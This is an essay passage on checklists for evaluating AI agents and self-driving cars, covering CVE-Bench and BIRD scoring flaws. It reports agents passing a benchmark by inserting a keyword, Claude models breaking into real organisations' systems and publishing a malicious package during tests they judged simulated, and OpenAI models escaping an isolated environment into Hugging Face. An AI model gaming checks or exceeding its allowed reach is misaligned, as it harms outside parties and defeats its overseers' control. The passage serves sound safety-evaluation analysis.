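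Of the ten benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues repaired and rescored only CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in websites and which some of the researchers had helped to build. One attack works by sending a database a command to pause and timing the reply. The benchmark checked only whether the word "SLEEP" appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by inserting the word anywhere. This inflated scores by 32.5%. Another attack required the agent to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agent could reach that server directly. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. The researchers report an overall reduction in overestimated performance of 33 percentage points but do not explain how the two figures combine.

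This is good evidence that items drawn from other benchmarks can reveal flaws in a new one. But like the trial on cockpit displays, it gives no detection rate and no comparison with a review done without the list. Also, people who had helped build the benchmark were unusually well placed to answer the questions.

When designers cannot remove a flaw, the list asks them to estimate its effect. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn questions into database queries. A check of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. If e is that share and p is the measured success rate, they estimate the true rate as:

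e + (1 − 2e)p

The leading system's score falls from 74.9% to about 69%, and given the remaining uncertainty, its true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth. The formula assumes every wrong reference answer reverses the verdict, which is doubtful for weak systems. It nearly doubles one system's score, from 10.4% to almost 20%, by assuming the system was right wherever it disagreed with a wrong reference answer.

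None of the 43 items covers whether an agent can reach real systems outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic said the set-up had lacked a careful check of all internet access paths before the evaluations began. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge is solvable, and state in the prompt what is out of bounds. It later found a fourth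 incident. Anthropic had first viewed the incidents as mainly operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It added a pre-release test that combines mixed signals about whether an exercise is real with a task that has no permitted solution, a combination missing from its earlier tests.

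### Failures that nobody has listed

Critics of such lists can argue that self-driving cars and AI agents will fail in ways that no one anticipates. An engineer can list a pump controller's inputs, but nobody can list everything a car might meet on a street, and no programmer writes out the reasoning that a language model will follow. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, describes a related difficulty with safety cases, which are usually defined for a given operating environment, while self-driving cars meet changing and incompletely defined ones. Zhu and colleagues likewise expect that more capable agents may bring problems their checklist does not address.

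However, many of the early failures were ordinary. Drivers know not to move off with somebody under the car, and learn about school buses before they get a licence. Examiners know to keep candidates away from the marking scheme. A network engineer would try to connect to the internet from a machine before trusting that it was cut off.

These cases cannot show what share of failures is foreseeable, since they attracted attention partly because the mistakes look so avoidable afterwards.

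At least one of the Anthropic incidents also involved something that no reviewer would have put on a list. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026, which was correct. It published the package, and 15 real systems installed it.

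Preventing the harm did not require anyone to foresee that argument. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A checklist item about what a system can reach covers many errors that its designers cannot predict, much as NEAR's hardwired watchdog could cut off a thruster no matter what had crashed the computer.

Isolation can fail in unforeseen ways too. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A tester who had carefully checked the known routes out of that environment could have recorded a pass. A robotaxi can't be isolated because it has to share the street with people, and it can block an ambulance even when it is standing still.

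A list for a young technology also needs frequent revision, because the record of failures is short and each serious one adds a lot to it. Anthropic published its new testing rules about a month after its first disclosure, though they apply only to tests run by Anthropic and its partners. UL 4600 was expected to have a new edition every year or two, but the current one predates both the Cruise crash and the Waymo recall. Developers who use it have to follow later accidents themselves and add the missing questions.
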